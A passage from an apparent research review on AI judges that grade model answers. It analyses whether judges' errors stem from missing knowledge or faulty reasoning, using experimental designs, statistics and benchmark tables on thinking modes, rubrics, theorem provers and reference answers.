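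Total accuracy is misleading too. Suppose that thinking and facts together correct every error that either corrects alone. Thinking corrects 60 errors, facts correct 90, and both together correct 150, which is exactly the sum. The totals suggest two separate groups of errors, one for each remedy. They add up only because the 30 errors that either remedy corrects happen to equal the 30 that need both. In general,

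$$T + F - B = \text{either} - \text{only both}$$

where $T$, $F$ and $B$ are the numbers of errors corrected by thinking, by facts and by both together. The totals therefore give the difference between the two overlapping groups but not the size of either one. For that, the experimenter has to follow each verdict through all the runs.

Because the rerun corrected 20 errors, the experimenter can conclude less from the small groups. Suppose that thinking and facts had no effect, and each error had a 10% chance of disappearing in any run. On average, about 18 errors would still appear to respond only to thinking, 18 only to facts, 2 to either one alone, and 16 only to both together. So more than half of the 30 apparent reasoning errors could be noise. Noise could explain a much smaller share of the 60 errors that respond only to facts.

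The effect of this instability depends on how it is distributed across verdicts. If it came from 40 borderline verdicts that each flip half the time, chance alone would put about 10 errors in the "either" group instead of 2. The experimenter can't just subtract the 20 from any one group. It is better to run every condition several times and count an error as corrected only if most runs reach the right verdict.

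Finally, the experimenter has to count the correct verdicts that became wrong. The rerun corrected 20 errors, but if the judge's accuracy is stable, it also turned about 20 of the 800 correct verdicts into errors. Suppose that thinking corrected 60 errors and introduced 24 new ones. The net gain is 36 correct verdicts, which raises accuracy from 80% to 83.6%. McNemar's test compares the two counts and excludes verdicts that stay the same. If thinking had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 60 to 24 would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

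Kumar and colleagues used this test on 562 errors that annotators had marked in 400 answers. The judge found 173 of the errors only with the source document and 25 only without it. This gain disappeared under a stricter rule for matching the judge's reported errors to the marked ones. The rule credited the judge for quoting the faulty passage, and the judge quoted so much of each answer when it lacked the document that the advantage of having it was lost.

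### The nearest published experiments

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, ran almost the whole crossed design on two small models, using 6,828 multiple-choice school science and language questions. (They are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who tested longer thinking on factual questions.) For each question, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write two relevant, two irrelevant and two misleading statements of similar length. They told Gemini to state general knowledge and not to analyse the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the first statement of each type.

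| Added statement | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Hunyuan-7B, thinking off | Hunyuan-7B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| Relevant | 90.3 | 97.1 | 81.6 | 89.3 |
| Irrelevant | 85.5 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| Misleading | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |

Without thinking, Hunyuan's accuracy rose by 11.5 points with the relevant statement, but it also rose by 3.2 points with the irrelevant statement used to control for length, so only about 8 points came from the content. The control also reduces the estimated overlap between the two remedies. Compared with no added statement, the separate gains from thinking and from facts add up to 5.3 points more than the gain from both together. By the formula above, if we ignore answers that got worse, errors that either remedy would correct outnumber those that need both by 5.3% of all questions.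 With the irrelevant statement as the baseline, the figure falls to 1.6%. For Qwen3, the two figures are 3.1% and 2.4%.

The second relevant statement helped much less than the first. It raised Hunyuan's accuracy by only 1.3 points with thinking turned off and slightly lowered Qwen3's. In the paper's example, which asks whether a sentence is a paradox or an apostrophe, the first statement defines the correct option and the second defines the wrong one. If this is typical, part of the first statement's benefit may have come from hinting at the correct option, a milder form of the problem with reference answers.

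*Thinking in a Crowd* also tracked individual questions with no added statement. Thinking changed 20.5% of Hunyuan's answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong. For Qwen3, the figures were 10.9% and 1.1%. Some of these changes would presumably have happened in a rerun anyway.

A false statement lowered Qwen3's score by 10.2 points without thinking and by 16.4 points with it. An error on a fact sheet could therefore make thinking look less useful than it is.

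Lee and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause of each failure. They took wrong lines of reasoning from eight small models and cut each one off partway. They then had the model continue from the same point after adding a prompt to reconsider (such as "Wait, let me double-check"), a relevant hint, or a hint for an unrelated problem. They focused on points from which the model had failed in all eight ordinary continuations. At these points, the unrelated hints did little, the prompts to reconsider helped modestly, and the relevant hints helped much more.

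Lee and colleagues call such points "knowledge-like", but eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't succeed. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of cases. When the team tried 64 continuations from each of 76 such points, 28 of the points led to a correct answer at least once. At those 28 points, relevant hints still helped far more than prompts to reconsider, so the models probably needed information they could seldom reach by themselves. This method doesn't transfer directly to judges, because a judge choosing between two verdicts will often be right at least once in eight attempts by luck.

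Kumar and colleagues crossed other factors in an experiment on a judge. On 166 answers, they varied whether the judge saw the question, the source document and a list of requirements that defined what counted as an error. The document accounted for the entire 32-percentage-point increase in the share of errors found, and the list of requirements reduced false complaints the most. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, and their original prediction, which also covered a second type of judge, had failed. Even so, the document and the requirements corrected different kinds of wrong verdict, so facts and grading rules need to be tested in separate runs.

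### When a missing fact leads to bad reasoning

*Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of language models to match patients to clinical trials. Several of the studies it covers count "lack of knowledge" and "incorrect reasoning" as separate errors, but the survey notes that a lack of knowledge often leads to incorrect reasoning.

For example, suppose a trial excludes patients who take blood thinners, and a patient's record lists apixaban. A model declares the patient eligible, and a judge that doesn't know apixaban is a blood thinner passes the answer, explaining that nothing in the record conflicts with the criteria. A reader could label this as bad reasoning, because the judge ignored a relevant line of the record, or as missing knowledge. Both descriptions are accurate, but an experiment can still show what corrects the verdict. If the judge fails the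 answer after reading that apixaban is a blood thinner, but still passes it after only extra thinking, the error is knowledge-bound.

A reasoning failure can also keep a judge from recalling a relevant fact. For example, a judge may be able to identify apixaban as a blood thinner but fail to do so because it never goes through the list of drugs. Asking only "Does the patient take a blood thinner?" might then be enough to prompt the recall.

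Thinking can also make a missing fact more harmful, as when gpt-oss-20b reasoned its way to a false date for John Mylopoulos. In a crossed experiment, thinking alone would turn some of such a judge's correct verdicts into errors, but thinking with the facts supplied would not. An experimenter who tracked only the judge's original errors would miss these new ones, because those verdicts started out correct.

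How much a fact helps also depends on the judge's ability to use it. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, larger models generally gained more from a relevant hint than smaller ones. If the same holds for judges, a strong judge may correct its verdict with the fact sheet alone, while a weaker one may also need more thinking, or may fail even with both. A larger thinking budget or a fuller fact sheet could also change which row of the table an error falls into, so a study that reports the share of knowledge-bound errors should also state which judge, thinking budget and fact sheet it used.

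## In which subjects does extra thinking improve grading?

Without a crossed experiment on judges, the best evidence comes from studies that switch a judge's thinking on and off and report accuracy by subject. These studies show fairly clearly in which subjects thinking raises accuracy, but they provide much less evidence about why, because none of them separately supplies the facts a judge might lack. In one of the studies, thinking lowers judges' accuracy in mathematics.

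### Mathematics and code

Zhang and colleagues tested small Qwen3 judges with thinking on and off, using nearly the same prompt, and found the largest gains in mathematics and code. The judge saw a question and two responses, without a reference answer, and picked the better response. With thinking off, it still wrote a short explanation before choosing, so the experiment compares a little reasoning with a lot. Across all subjects, thinking raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion model, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion model. With thinking on, the smallest model used about 19 times as many tokens, and the other two used about six times as many.

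One of the mathematics items depends on how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, so the answer is 8. One response undercounted the contribution of 49. Without thinking, the judge preferred that response because its explanation was more detailed. With thinking, it wrote out the formula, which was evidently already stored in its weights, got 8 and picked the other response.

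*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested judges from the same family on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in four categories, and showed them each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts without and with thinking. The "Reasoning" category covers mathematics and code.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
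| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

The two larger judges gained most on Reasoning, by 21 and 19 points. According to the paper's text, the gap is widest on Chat Hard, which contains pairs with subtle differences, but in its table the gap is wider on Reasoning at every size. Even with thinking, the smallest judge stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety, which is worse than chance.

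Random errors don't explain the gain from thinking on Reasoning. Combining three verdicts that the 4B judge gave without thinking raised its score by only 0.7 points, even though this took more computation than letting it think once.

A good part of the gain from thinking comes from reduced sensitivity to the order of the responses. On a sample of Reasoning pairs, the 4B judge picked the same response in both orders 76.4% of the time without thinking and 96.4% of the time with it. When its pick changes with the order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the 23.6% of pairs where this happened without thinking account for about 11.8 of the 22.9 points of error. Thinking cut these errors to about 1.8 points. It also cut the errors where the judge picked the wrong response in both orders, from about 11 points to 2.

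So roughly half of the gain seems to come from reducing position bias rather than from fixing faulty reasoning. But the two are hard to separate, because position bias may decide the verdict only when the judge hasn't worked out which response is right.

There is less evidence for code than for mathematics. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* pools the two subjects. Zhang and colleagues separate them, but one of their three benchmarks, JudgeBench, has only 73 pairs on code, so one verdict changes the score by 1.4 points. In both subjects, some of the corrected errors were probably recall failures, since a judge may need to recall a theorem or how a library function behaves before it can check an answer.

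### When the judge already has the answer

*SLMJury* seems to contradict all this. It tested 13 small judges with a budget of 10 tokens for the verdict and again with up to 8,192. Eight of the 13 did better with 10 tokens in mathematics, while eight did better with the longer budget in general reasoning, which covers everyday scenes, pronouns and common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts at each budget for five of the judges.

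| Judge | GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | ARC-Easy (school science) | WinoGrande (pronouns) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2 → 94.5 | 93.1 → 90.9 | 60.8 → 85.9 | 64.4 → 85.4 | 56.4 → 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.4 → 89.7 | 91.1 → 89.4 | 86.9 → 85.8 | 91.6 → 75.5 | 82.7 → 77.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7 → 91.6 | 93.8 → 92.7 | 83.1 → 87.8 | 71.4 → 94.6 | 76.5 → 85.5 |
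| Qwen3-14B | 96.2 → 91.6 | 94.1 → 93.5 | 87.9 → 87.3 | 93.2 → 94.7 | 84.9 → 85.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97.0 → 90.3 | 92.1 → 91.9 | 88.0 → 88.0 | 93.9 → 92.7 | 86.0 → 85.5 |

The result for mathematics most likely reversed because the judges in *SLMJury* had the reference answer and, for mathematics, usually a full worked solution too. They only had to check whether two numbers matched, whereas Zhang and colleagues' judges had to work out for themselves which response was right. Comparing two numbers takes no mathematics, so extra thinking could do little to improve the grading.

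The two prompts also set different tasks. The prompt for short verdicts limited the judge to the final answer, which was also the only basis for the labels. A judge that reasons step by step may notice a faulty derivation behind a correct number and mark the answer wrong, which counts as an error here, although a strict teacher might do the same. Some of the losses in mathematics may therefore come from a different grading standard.

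*SLMJury* concludes that the structure of the task, not the judge's capability, determines whether thinking helps. Its own results make this doubtful. On the same pronoun questions, thinking raised Qwen3-4B's score by 23 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 16, while the two 14B judges hardly changed. The explanation that resolving a pronoun takes several steps is also odd, since the prompt gave the judge the right option. Qwen2.5-7B graded easy science questions correctly only 60.8% of the time at the short budget, even though it was given the answer, so a lack of science knowledge wasn't the problem. It may have had trouble matching a long response to a short reference, and room to write would help with that in any subject.

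Some of the remaining errors probably come from wrong labels, so neither knowledge nor extra thinking would correct them. On HellaSwag, where a model has to choose how an everyday scene continues, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all scored between 79.2% and 79.7%, at both budgets. Two other versions of Phi-4 that always think also scored 79.7%. *SLMJury* attributes these low scores to the commonsense that the questions demand. But five judges from two families are unlikely to share the same gap in commonsense, to within half a point, when all of them could see the correct option. A more natural explanation is that about a fifth of the labels are wrong, perhaps because the program that extracts the student's final answer misread it.

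### Proofs with every fact on the page

In formal logic, a judge's errors are least likely to come from missing facts, because the problem states everything the judge needs. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 generated problems, each with a list of rules and facts and a conclusion to prove. In one, the conclusion is that a research team completes its study of drought-resistant wheat. Each problem has between 2 and 19 valid proofs, with about six steps on average. Models wrote proofs, and human annotators with a background in formal logic checked them. The table shows how often different evaluators agreed with the annotators.

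| Evaluator | Agreement on single steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking, plus a theorem prover | 98.8% | 95.2% |

Thinking raised DeepSeek's agreement on whole proofs by 12 points. Adding a theorem prover, a program that mechanically checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, raised it by 24 points. The language model then only translates each step into formal notation. The prover adds no facts about the proofs' subject matter, so the errors it removed came from faulty checking. The combined system also worked without the reference proofs that the three AI judges were given. This is the clearest evidence in any subject that errors were not knowledge-bound, although it rests on one model and on annotators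 who co-wrote the paper.

Even with extra thinking, about one verdict in six was wrong. Wu and colleagues found that AI judges tend to fill gaps in a proof. One proof concluded that something was "controlled" because it was "operational" and had "dispensers". The problem included a rule connecting these conditions, but the proof didn't cite it. The prover rejected the step, while the AI judges accepted it.

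A judge fills a gap when it accepts a step by using a rule that appears elsewhere in the problem but that the step doesn't cite. The judge already has the rule and should not be using it here, so supplying it again would change nothing. Many human markers would also pass the step, since the rule is on the page and the conclusion is true. The judge needs an instruction to accept only what a step cites, although nobody seems to have tested whether judges would follow one.

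The opposite error also occurred when DeepSeek, run without thinking, rejected a valid step because the step combined several inferences. This looks like an ordinary reasoning-bound error, which a judge could avoid by working through each inference separately.

### What a "knowledge" category contains

Zhang and colleagues found small or negative gains from extra thinking for knowledge items on all three benchmarks they used. The make-up of those benchmarks gives reason to doubt that missing facts were the cause, although the results seem to support the simple account.

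In JudgeBench, 308 of the 620 pairs are in the knowledge category. These pairs come from college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, including physics, chemistry and law. A physics question at that level often requires calculating one quantity from a few others. Most language models can produce the formula, so the likely mistake is in the calculation.

RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, separates knowledge from mathematics differently. Its mathematics category runs from middle-school topics to calculus, combinatorics and college-level chemistry. A chemistry calculation is thus a knowledge item in one benchmark and a mathematics item in the other, although the same judge would make the same mistake on it. RewardBench 2 also has a separate 475-item factuality category, which tests whether a judge notices hallucinations and basic factual errors. This category is closer to a test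 of pure recall, but a judge can also catch some hallucinations because they contradict the rest of the answer.

Extra thinking can produce a small net gain by correcting many verdicts and spoiling almost as many. On factual recall, though, Zhang and colleagues report that the judges usually agree with each other with and without thinking, which leaves little to improve. In their example, two responses explain why Mars looks red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide. The judge picked iron oxide in both modes because it could recall the fact without extra thinking.

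A judge can also give the same verdict in both modes because it lacks the necessary fact, as with the crane lease. If it then picks the longer response in both modes, the verdicts will always agree but will be right only when the longer response happens to be correct.

Accuracy alone doesn't separate these cases either. Suppose that a judge knows the relevant fact for a share $k$ of the pairs and always gets those right, and that it guesses on the others. Its accuracy is

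$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

An accuracy of 80% then means that $k$ is 60%, so the judge lacks the fact for 40% of the pairs. If thinking adds nothing, this judge scores 80% in both modes. A judge that knows every fact would also score 80% in both modes if a fifth of the pairs were labeled wrongly. Supplying the facts would raise the first judge's accuracy to 100% and leave the second's unchanged, but the benchmark comparisons do not include that step.

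### How thinking spoils a correct verdict

Zhang and colleagues also found pairs that the judge got right without thinking but wrong with it. In one pair, the responses answer a multiple-choice question from JudgeBench's knowledge category about testing a patient's sense of vibration. Without thinking, the judge chose the correct response, which answered D. With thinking, it decided that the question was really about the tuning fork and that the answer should be I, which specified a 128-hertz fork. It also criticised the correct response for not explaining why 128 hertz is better than 256, and chose the other response.

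Zhang and colleagues count this among the cases where thinking widens the scope of the evaluation and brings in irrelevant points. But the judge did not show in either mode that it knew the right answer. In its first verdict, it called both responses accurate and preferred the correct one for being more detailed and for committing to a single option. The item may well be knowledge-bound, with chance explaining both the correct first verdict and the incorrect second one.

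Their results for another model family suggest that thinking turns a fair number of correct verdicts into wrong ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge scored 67.3% without thinking, and a version further trained to reason scored 79.9%. A routing method that used the thinking judge for only some of the pairs scored 80.9%. The one-point difference is small, but routing could only have scored higher if the non-thinking judge was right on some pairs that the thinking judge got wrong.

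In mathematics, the solution under review can mislead a judge. This happened in *SLMJury* to a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, which lost more than ten points on school mathematics and fell from 91.3% to 79.5% on competition problems. *SLMJury* calls this "reasoning sycophancy" because the judge defers to the student's working instead of checking the result independently. A judge without a reference answer would have even less to check the solution against.

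Thinking can also make a judge too critical. *SLMJury* told some judges to be strict. This lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 1.4 points at the short budget and by 11.9 points at the long one, where it began to doubt correct answers. The instruction changed the accuracy of the two 14B judges in the same test by less than half a point at either budget.

It is unclear how far these failures persist in stronger judges. All the judges in these comparisons except DeepSeek-V3.2 have at most 14 billion parameters, and current commercial models are far more capable. Zhang and colleagues found that larger judges have less room to improve, because they make fewer mistakes without thinking. A current model may recognize without extra thinking that 49 contains two factors of 7. Thinking would then probably help only on harder problems.

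### Safety and writing

In some subjects, the judge's main difficulty is knowing what the graders wanted. Safety is the best-documented case. The 1.7B judge in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* gained 0.1 points on safety items from thinking and 12.9 points from a written rubric. For the 4B judge, the gains were 3.5 and 11.2 points. The rubrics defined a proper refusal, required the judge to penalise hedging, and covered the mistake of refusing a harmless request. The graders decide how much hedging is too much, so a judge can't work it out by thinking. The smallest judge got worse with the rubric, perhaps because it couldn't follow it.

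Supplying a rubric adds to the context, just as supplying a missing fact does, so an experimenter might call these safety errors knowledge-bound even though no fact about the subject was missing.

For ratings of writing, the effect of thinking seems to depend on who supplied the labels. *SLMJury* compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with additional training to think before it answers. Both rated 1,600 summaries and 80 sets of conversations. The paper measured their agreement with the labels by rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge puts the items in the same order as the labels and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On the conversations, which two much larger models had scored, the correlation was 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning and 0.22 for Phi-4. On the summaries, which human experts had scored, it was 0.48 for Phi-4-Reasoning and 0.52 for Phi-4.

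### Law: missing provisions or a stricter examiner?

Legal work requires both knowledge of provisions and skill in argument, so it should produce both knowledge-bound and reasoning-bound errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the main study, tested three models on the entrance examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model took a multiple-choice test and then wrote a full decision on an invented case. The official examining committee marked the decisions and passed none of them. GPT-4o also marked them, and its assessments often differed from the committee's.

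GPT-4o graded each decision out of 100 points, using eight criteria from the committee's documents. It could award 30 points for the use of existing, necessary and applicable provisions, 30 for the analysis of the facts, 20 for the structure of the decision, and 20 for wording and style. The prompt contained the criteria and scoring instructions, followed by the candidate's decision. As the study describes the setup, GPT-4o had no text of the law to check citations against.

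Gaps in legal knowledge could therefore explain some of the disagreement. Awarding the 30 points for provisions requires knowing whether a cited article exists and applies. The candidates' multiple-choice results suggest that models' weights don't fully contain Polish procurement law. On 249 questions from earlier years, the candidates' average score rose from 71.1% closed-book to 83.6% when a search system supplied provisions and past rulings.

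The gain was not reliable. In the 2025 examination, a simpler search raised GPT-4.1 from 72% to 84% but lowered Claude 4 Sonnet from 64% to 54%, though both had the same provisions in the prompt. That drop is only five answers out of 50 and may be partly chance, but it shows why a judge may still make errors in law after someone supplies the statute.

A different standard could explain the disagreement just as well. If the judge marks each criterion separately under GPT-4o's scheme, a decision that rests on an invented article loses at most the 30 points for provisions and can still score 70. An experienced adjudicator might fail it outright. The study notes that legal answers must always be correct, not just correct on average.

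These explanations can be tested separately. If the judge does not know the relevant law, its marks should move closer to the committee's once it can read the cited articles. If it applies a different standard from the committee, its marks should move closer once the prompt states that a decision with an invented provision fails. The study does not show whether thinking would help, because it did not compare GPT-4o with a thinking judge.

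Human examiners aren't a fixed standard either. Early reports put GPT-4 above the average candidate in the multiple-choice part of the American bar examination. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that later studies converted its score more conservatively and placed it between the 40th and 60th percentile. They also found that whether it had passed depended heavily on the rubric and the scaling. For the Polish decisions there was only one official verdict, so it is unknown how far a second committee would have agreed with the first. In finance, the specialists whom Krumdick and colleagues hired often disagreed.

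### The likely causes by subject

Medicine and finance lack a matched comparison of judges with and without thinking. In *Medmarks*, models answered medical questions somewhat better at higher reasoning effort, but that doesn't show how well they would grade. The finance benchmark of Krumdick and colleagues varies the reference answer instead of the amount of thinking.

No published study seems to have directly measured what share of a judge's errors in any subject is knowledge-bound or reasoning-bound. Wu and colleagues come closest, but only because their problems require no outside facts. The causes in the table are inferences from how accuracy changed when judges used extra thinking, a rubric or a theorem prover.

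| Subject | Effect of thinking on judges | Likely dominant cause of errors | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no reference answer | Large gain | Too little reasoning, partly visible as position bias | Fairly strong, but mostly from one family of small models |
| Mathematics, with a reference answer | Often a small loss | Following the student's working, or a stricter standard than the label | Moderate |
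| Code | Large gain | Too little reasoning | Moderate, often pooled with mathematics |
| Formal logic, all premises given | Gain of 12 points on whole proofs | Faulty checking, then filling gaps | Strong that facts were not missing, but from one model |
| Factual questions | Little or none | Unclear: missing facts, failed recall or wrong labels | Weak |
| Safety | Little | A different grading standard | Moderate, from three small judges |
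| Law | Not tested | Missing provisions or a different standard | Weak |
| Medicine | Not tested in matched judges | Probably mixed | Weak |
| Finance | Not tested in matched judges | Probably mixed, with frequent disagreement among experts | Weak |

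## How far do reference answers make up for missing knowledge?

The finance study by Krumdick and colleagues varied the reference answer in the judge's prompt, but not how long the judge thought. The judges, GPT-4o and four open-weight models, had all answered the questions themselves, and the experts had graded those answers. The team could therefore compare how well a judge graded answers to questions it had got right and to questions it had got wrong.

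### When the judge can't answer the question

The judges reasoned step by step and gave five verdicts on each response, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows Cohen's kappa between judge and experts when the judge graded one response at a time, first without a reference and then with an expert's reference.

| Judge | Questions the judge had answered correctly | Questions the judge had answered wrongly |
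|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. An expert's reference raised their agreement with the experts (kappa) by 0.47 to 0.65 on those questions, but by only 0.12 to 0.23 on questions they had answered correctly. Comparing kappa directly between the two sets of questions is riskier, because it also depends on how many of the graded responses are correct. This may be why GPT-4o with a reference agreed with the experts more on questions it had answered wrongly than on those it had answered correctly.

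Giving a judge a good reference can improve grading more than switching to a stronger judge. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B only 46.3%, yet Qwen with expert references graded the same responses better than GPT-4o did without them. *Reference-Guided Verdict*, a 2024 paper, had already reported that models that answered a question wrongly could still judge answers to it accurately when given a reference.

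These gains don't show how many of the errors were knowledge-bound, because the references contain full worked solutions, which supply the reasoning as well as the knowledge. The experts also saw the same references when they graded the responses, so some of the agreement between judge and expert may come from relying on the same text.

Another comparison helps with that second problem. The team took GPT-4o answers that the experts had marked correct and used them as references. The table gives the kappa across all five judges on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

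| Reference in the prompt | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, marked correct by the experts | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's reference, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

About two-thirds of the gain remained when GPT-4o's answers were used as references, and the difference between 0.61 and 0.69 is within the margins of error. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference has to be correct but that a human doesn't have to write it. Checking an answer usually takes less time than writing one, so this makes references faster to produce. But GPT-4o could only supply references for questions it got right, and judges need references most on the questions that models get wrong.

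The team also gave each judge its own answer as the reference. Like extra thinking, this adds no outside information. When the judges compared two responses, their own answers raised kappa for all five on questions they had answered correctly (for Phi-4, from 0.67 to 0.88). On questions they had answered wrongly, kappa rose for none of them, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.30 to 0.16. The simple account predicts this result, but it would also be expected from the design alone, because the reference was correct when the judge had answered correctly and misleading otherwise.

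### Leniency without a reference

An AI judge that lacks both the knowledge to answer a question and a reference answer tends to accept too many wrong answers. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages. They first assessed the judges' task knowledge, then varied whether and where the prompt included the reference answer. Without the reference, the judges credited too many wrong answers. Adding it reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. Reversing a verdict doesn't always correct it, but the reversals generally agreed with human graders on the subset that humans had checked.

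Judges show the same leniency when they give scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time, without references. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, apparently because most responses look strong in isolation. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a page from AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, describes a similar result for programming. Fourteen models judged feedback on 366 buggy Python programs, and most nearly always agreed with the model that wrote it, whether or not that model was right.

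If most judges that lack a fact behave like the one in the crane lease example, missing knowledge should cause more wrong passes than wrong fails. There are exceptions. The judge in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, for example, rejected over half the correct answers once it saw the question.

Leniency also makes models look more alike than they are. If a judge passes every correct answer and a share $l$ of the wrong ones, a model with true accuracy $p$ will score

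$$p + l(1-p)$$

If a judge passes half of the wrong answers ($l = 1/2$), models that are right 40% and 80% of the time score 70% and 90%, which halves the difference between them. The ranking stays the same if the judge is equally lenient to every model, but judges often aren't. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own wrong responses more often than those of other models, as one might expect if a model makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. Giving the judge an expert's reference answer reduced this gap but didn't close it.

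### Swapping the reference

All this assumes that the judge follows the reference it gets. *Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 judges on that assumption by replacing correct references with wrong ones. The researchers used up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, including SciQ, a set of school science questions. For every question they had GPT-4o write one sentence that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped reference. The judge's task was to grade each sentence against whichever reference was in the prompt. One question asks how many University of California campuses there are, and it gives four pairings:

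| Reference in the prompt | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | There are 10 | Correct |
| 10 (original) | There are 126 | Incorrect |
| 126 (swapped) | There are 126 | Correct |
| 126 (swapped) | There are 10 | Incorrect |

The main measure is the accuracy gap,

$$\text{gap} = \text{ACC}_{\text{original}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{swapped}}$$

where each term is the judge's accuracy over the two pairings with that reference. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero.

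When the researchers swapped in an answer of the same type from another SciQ question, accuracy fell much more for some models than for others. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Qwen3-30B's from 98.6% to 49.3%. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 from 97.6% to 95.3%.

GPT-4o's accuracy was near 50% because it rejected nearly every answer, not because it was guessing. The next table splits the verdicts for the swapped SciQ references by which answer the judge was grading.

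| Judge | Accepted the answer that matches the swapped reference (ideal: 100%) | Accepted the original answer, which contradicts it (ideal: 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. No answer could do that after the swap, so it usually marked both the original and the swapped answer wrong. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own knowledge and accepted the original answer three times out of four, although the reference contradicted it. A judge that knew every fact and ignored the reference would get all of these verdicts wrong.

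### A failure of too much knowledge

A judge that had never learned how many campuses the university has would have little reason to doubt a reference answer of 126. This error therefore has the opposite cause to a knowledge-bound one, since the judge's knowledge interferes with the task.

Two results support this explanation. GPT-4o did much better on SciQ (77.1%) when the false reference was plausible, such as the claim that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. When the researchers swapped in the names of people with very many or very few Wikipedia views, the famous names produced larger gaps for every judge. A judge probably has enough knowledge about Dwayne Johnson to rule out that he played the Elephant Man, but less knowledge that conflicts with an obscure name.

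On FreshQA, which labels questions by how fast their answers change, judges followed swapped references more closely for fast-changing facts than for facts that never change. Presumably training gives a model a firmer answer to a question about chemistry than to one about who currently holds a record. Larger models weren't consistently better at following the reference, and some were worse than smaller ones from the same family.

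Another test in *Judging Against the Reference* used only questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. The gap almost disappeared. The paper takes this as evidence that judges can follow the procedure when the reference agrees with their stored knowledge.

More encouragingly, the same result suggests that a judge won't disregard a reference just because it contradicts the judge's own answer. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge, but the judge graded about as accurately with it as with its own answer. To disregard a reference, a judge probably also has to be confident, and a wrong answer is often little more than a guess. This fits the finance results, where references helped most on the questions that judges had got wrong. The hard case would be a judge that is confident and mistaken,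 such as one that has firmly stored a twenty-four-month limit for short-term leases.

### Prompted reasoning and trained thinking

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step had mixed effects. The table gives its accuracy gap in percentage points with three prompts.

| Dataset and type of swap | Standard prompt | "Use only the reference" | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 66.2 |
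| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 40.3 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 35.0 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 15.7 |
| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 17.8 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
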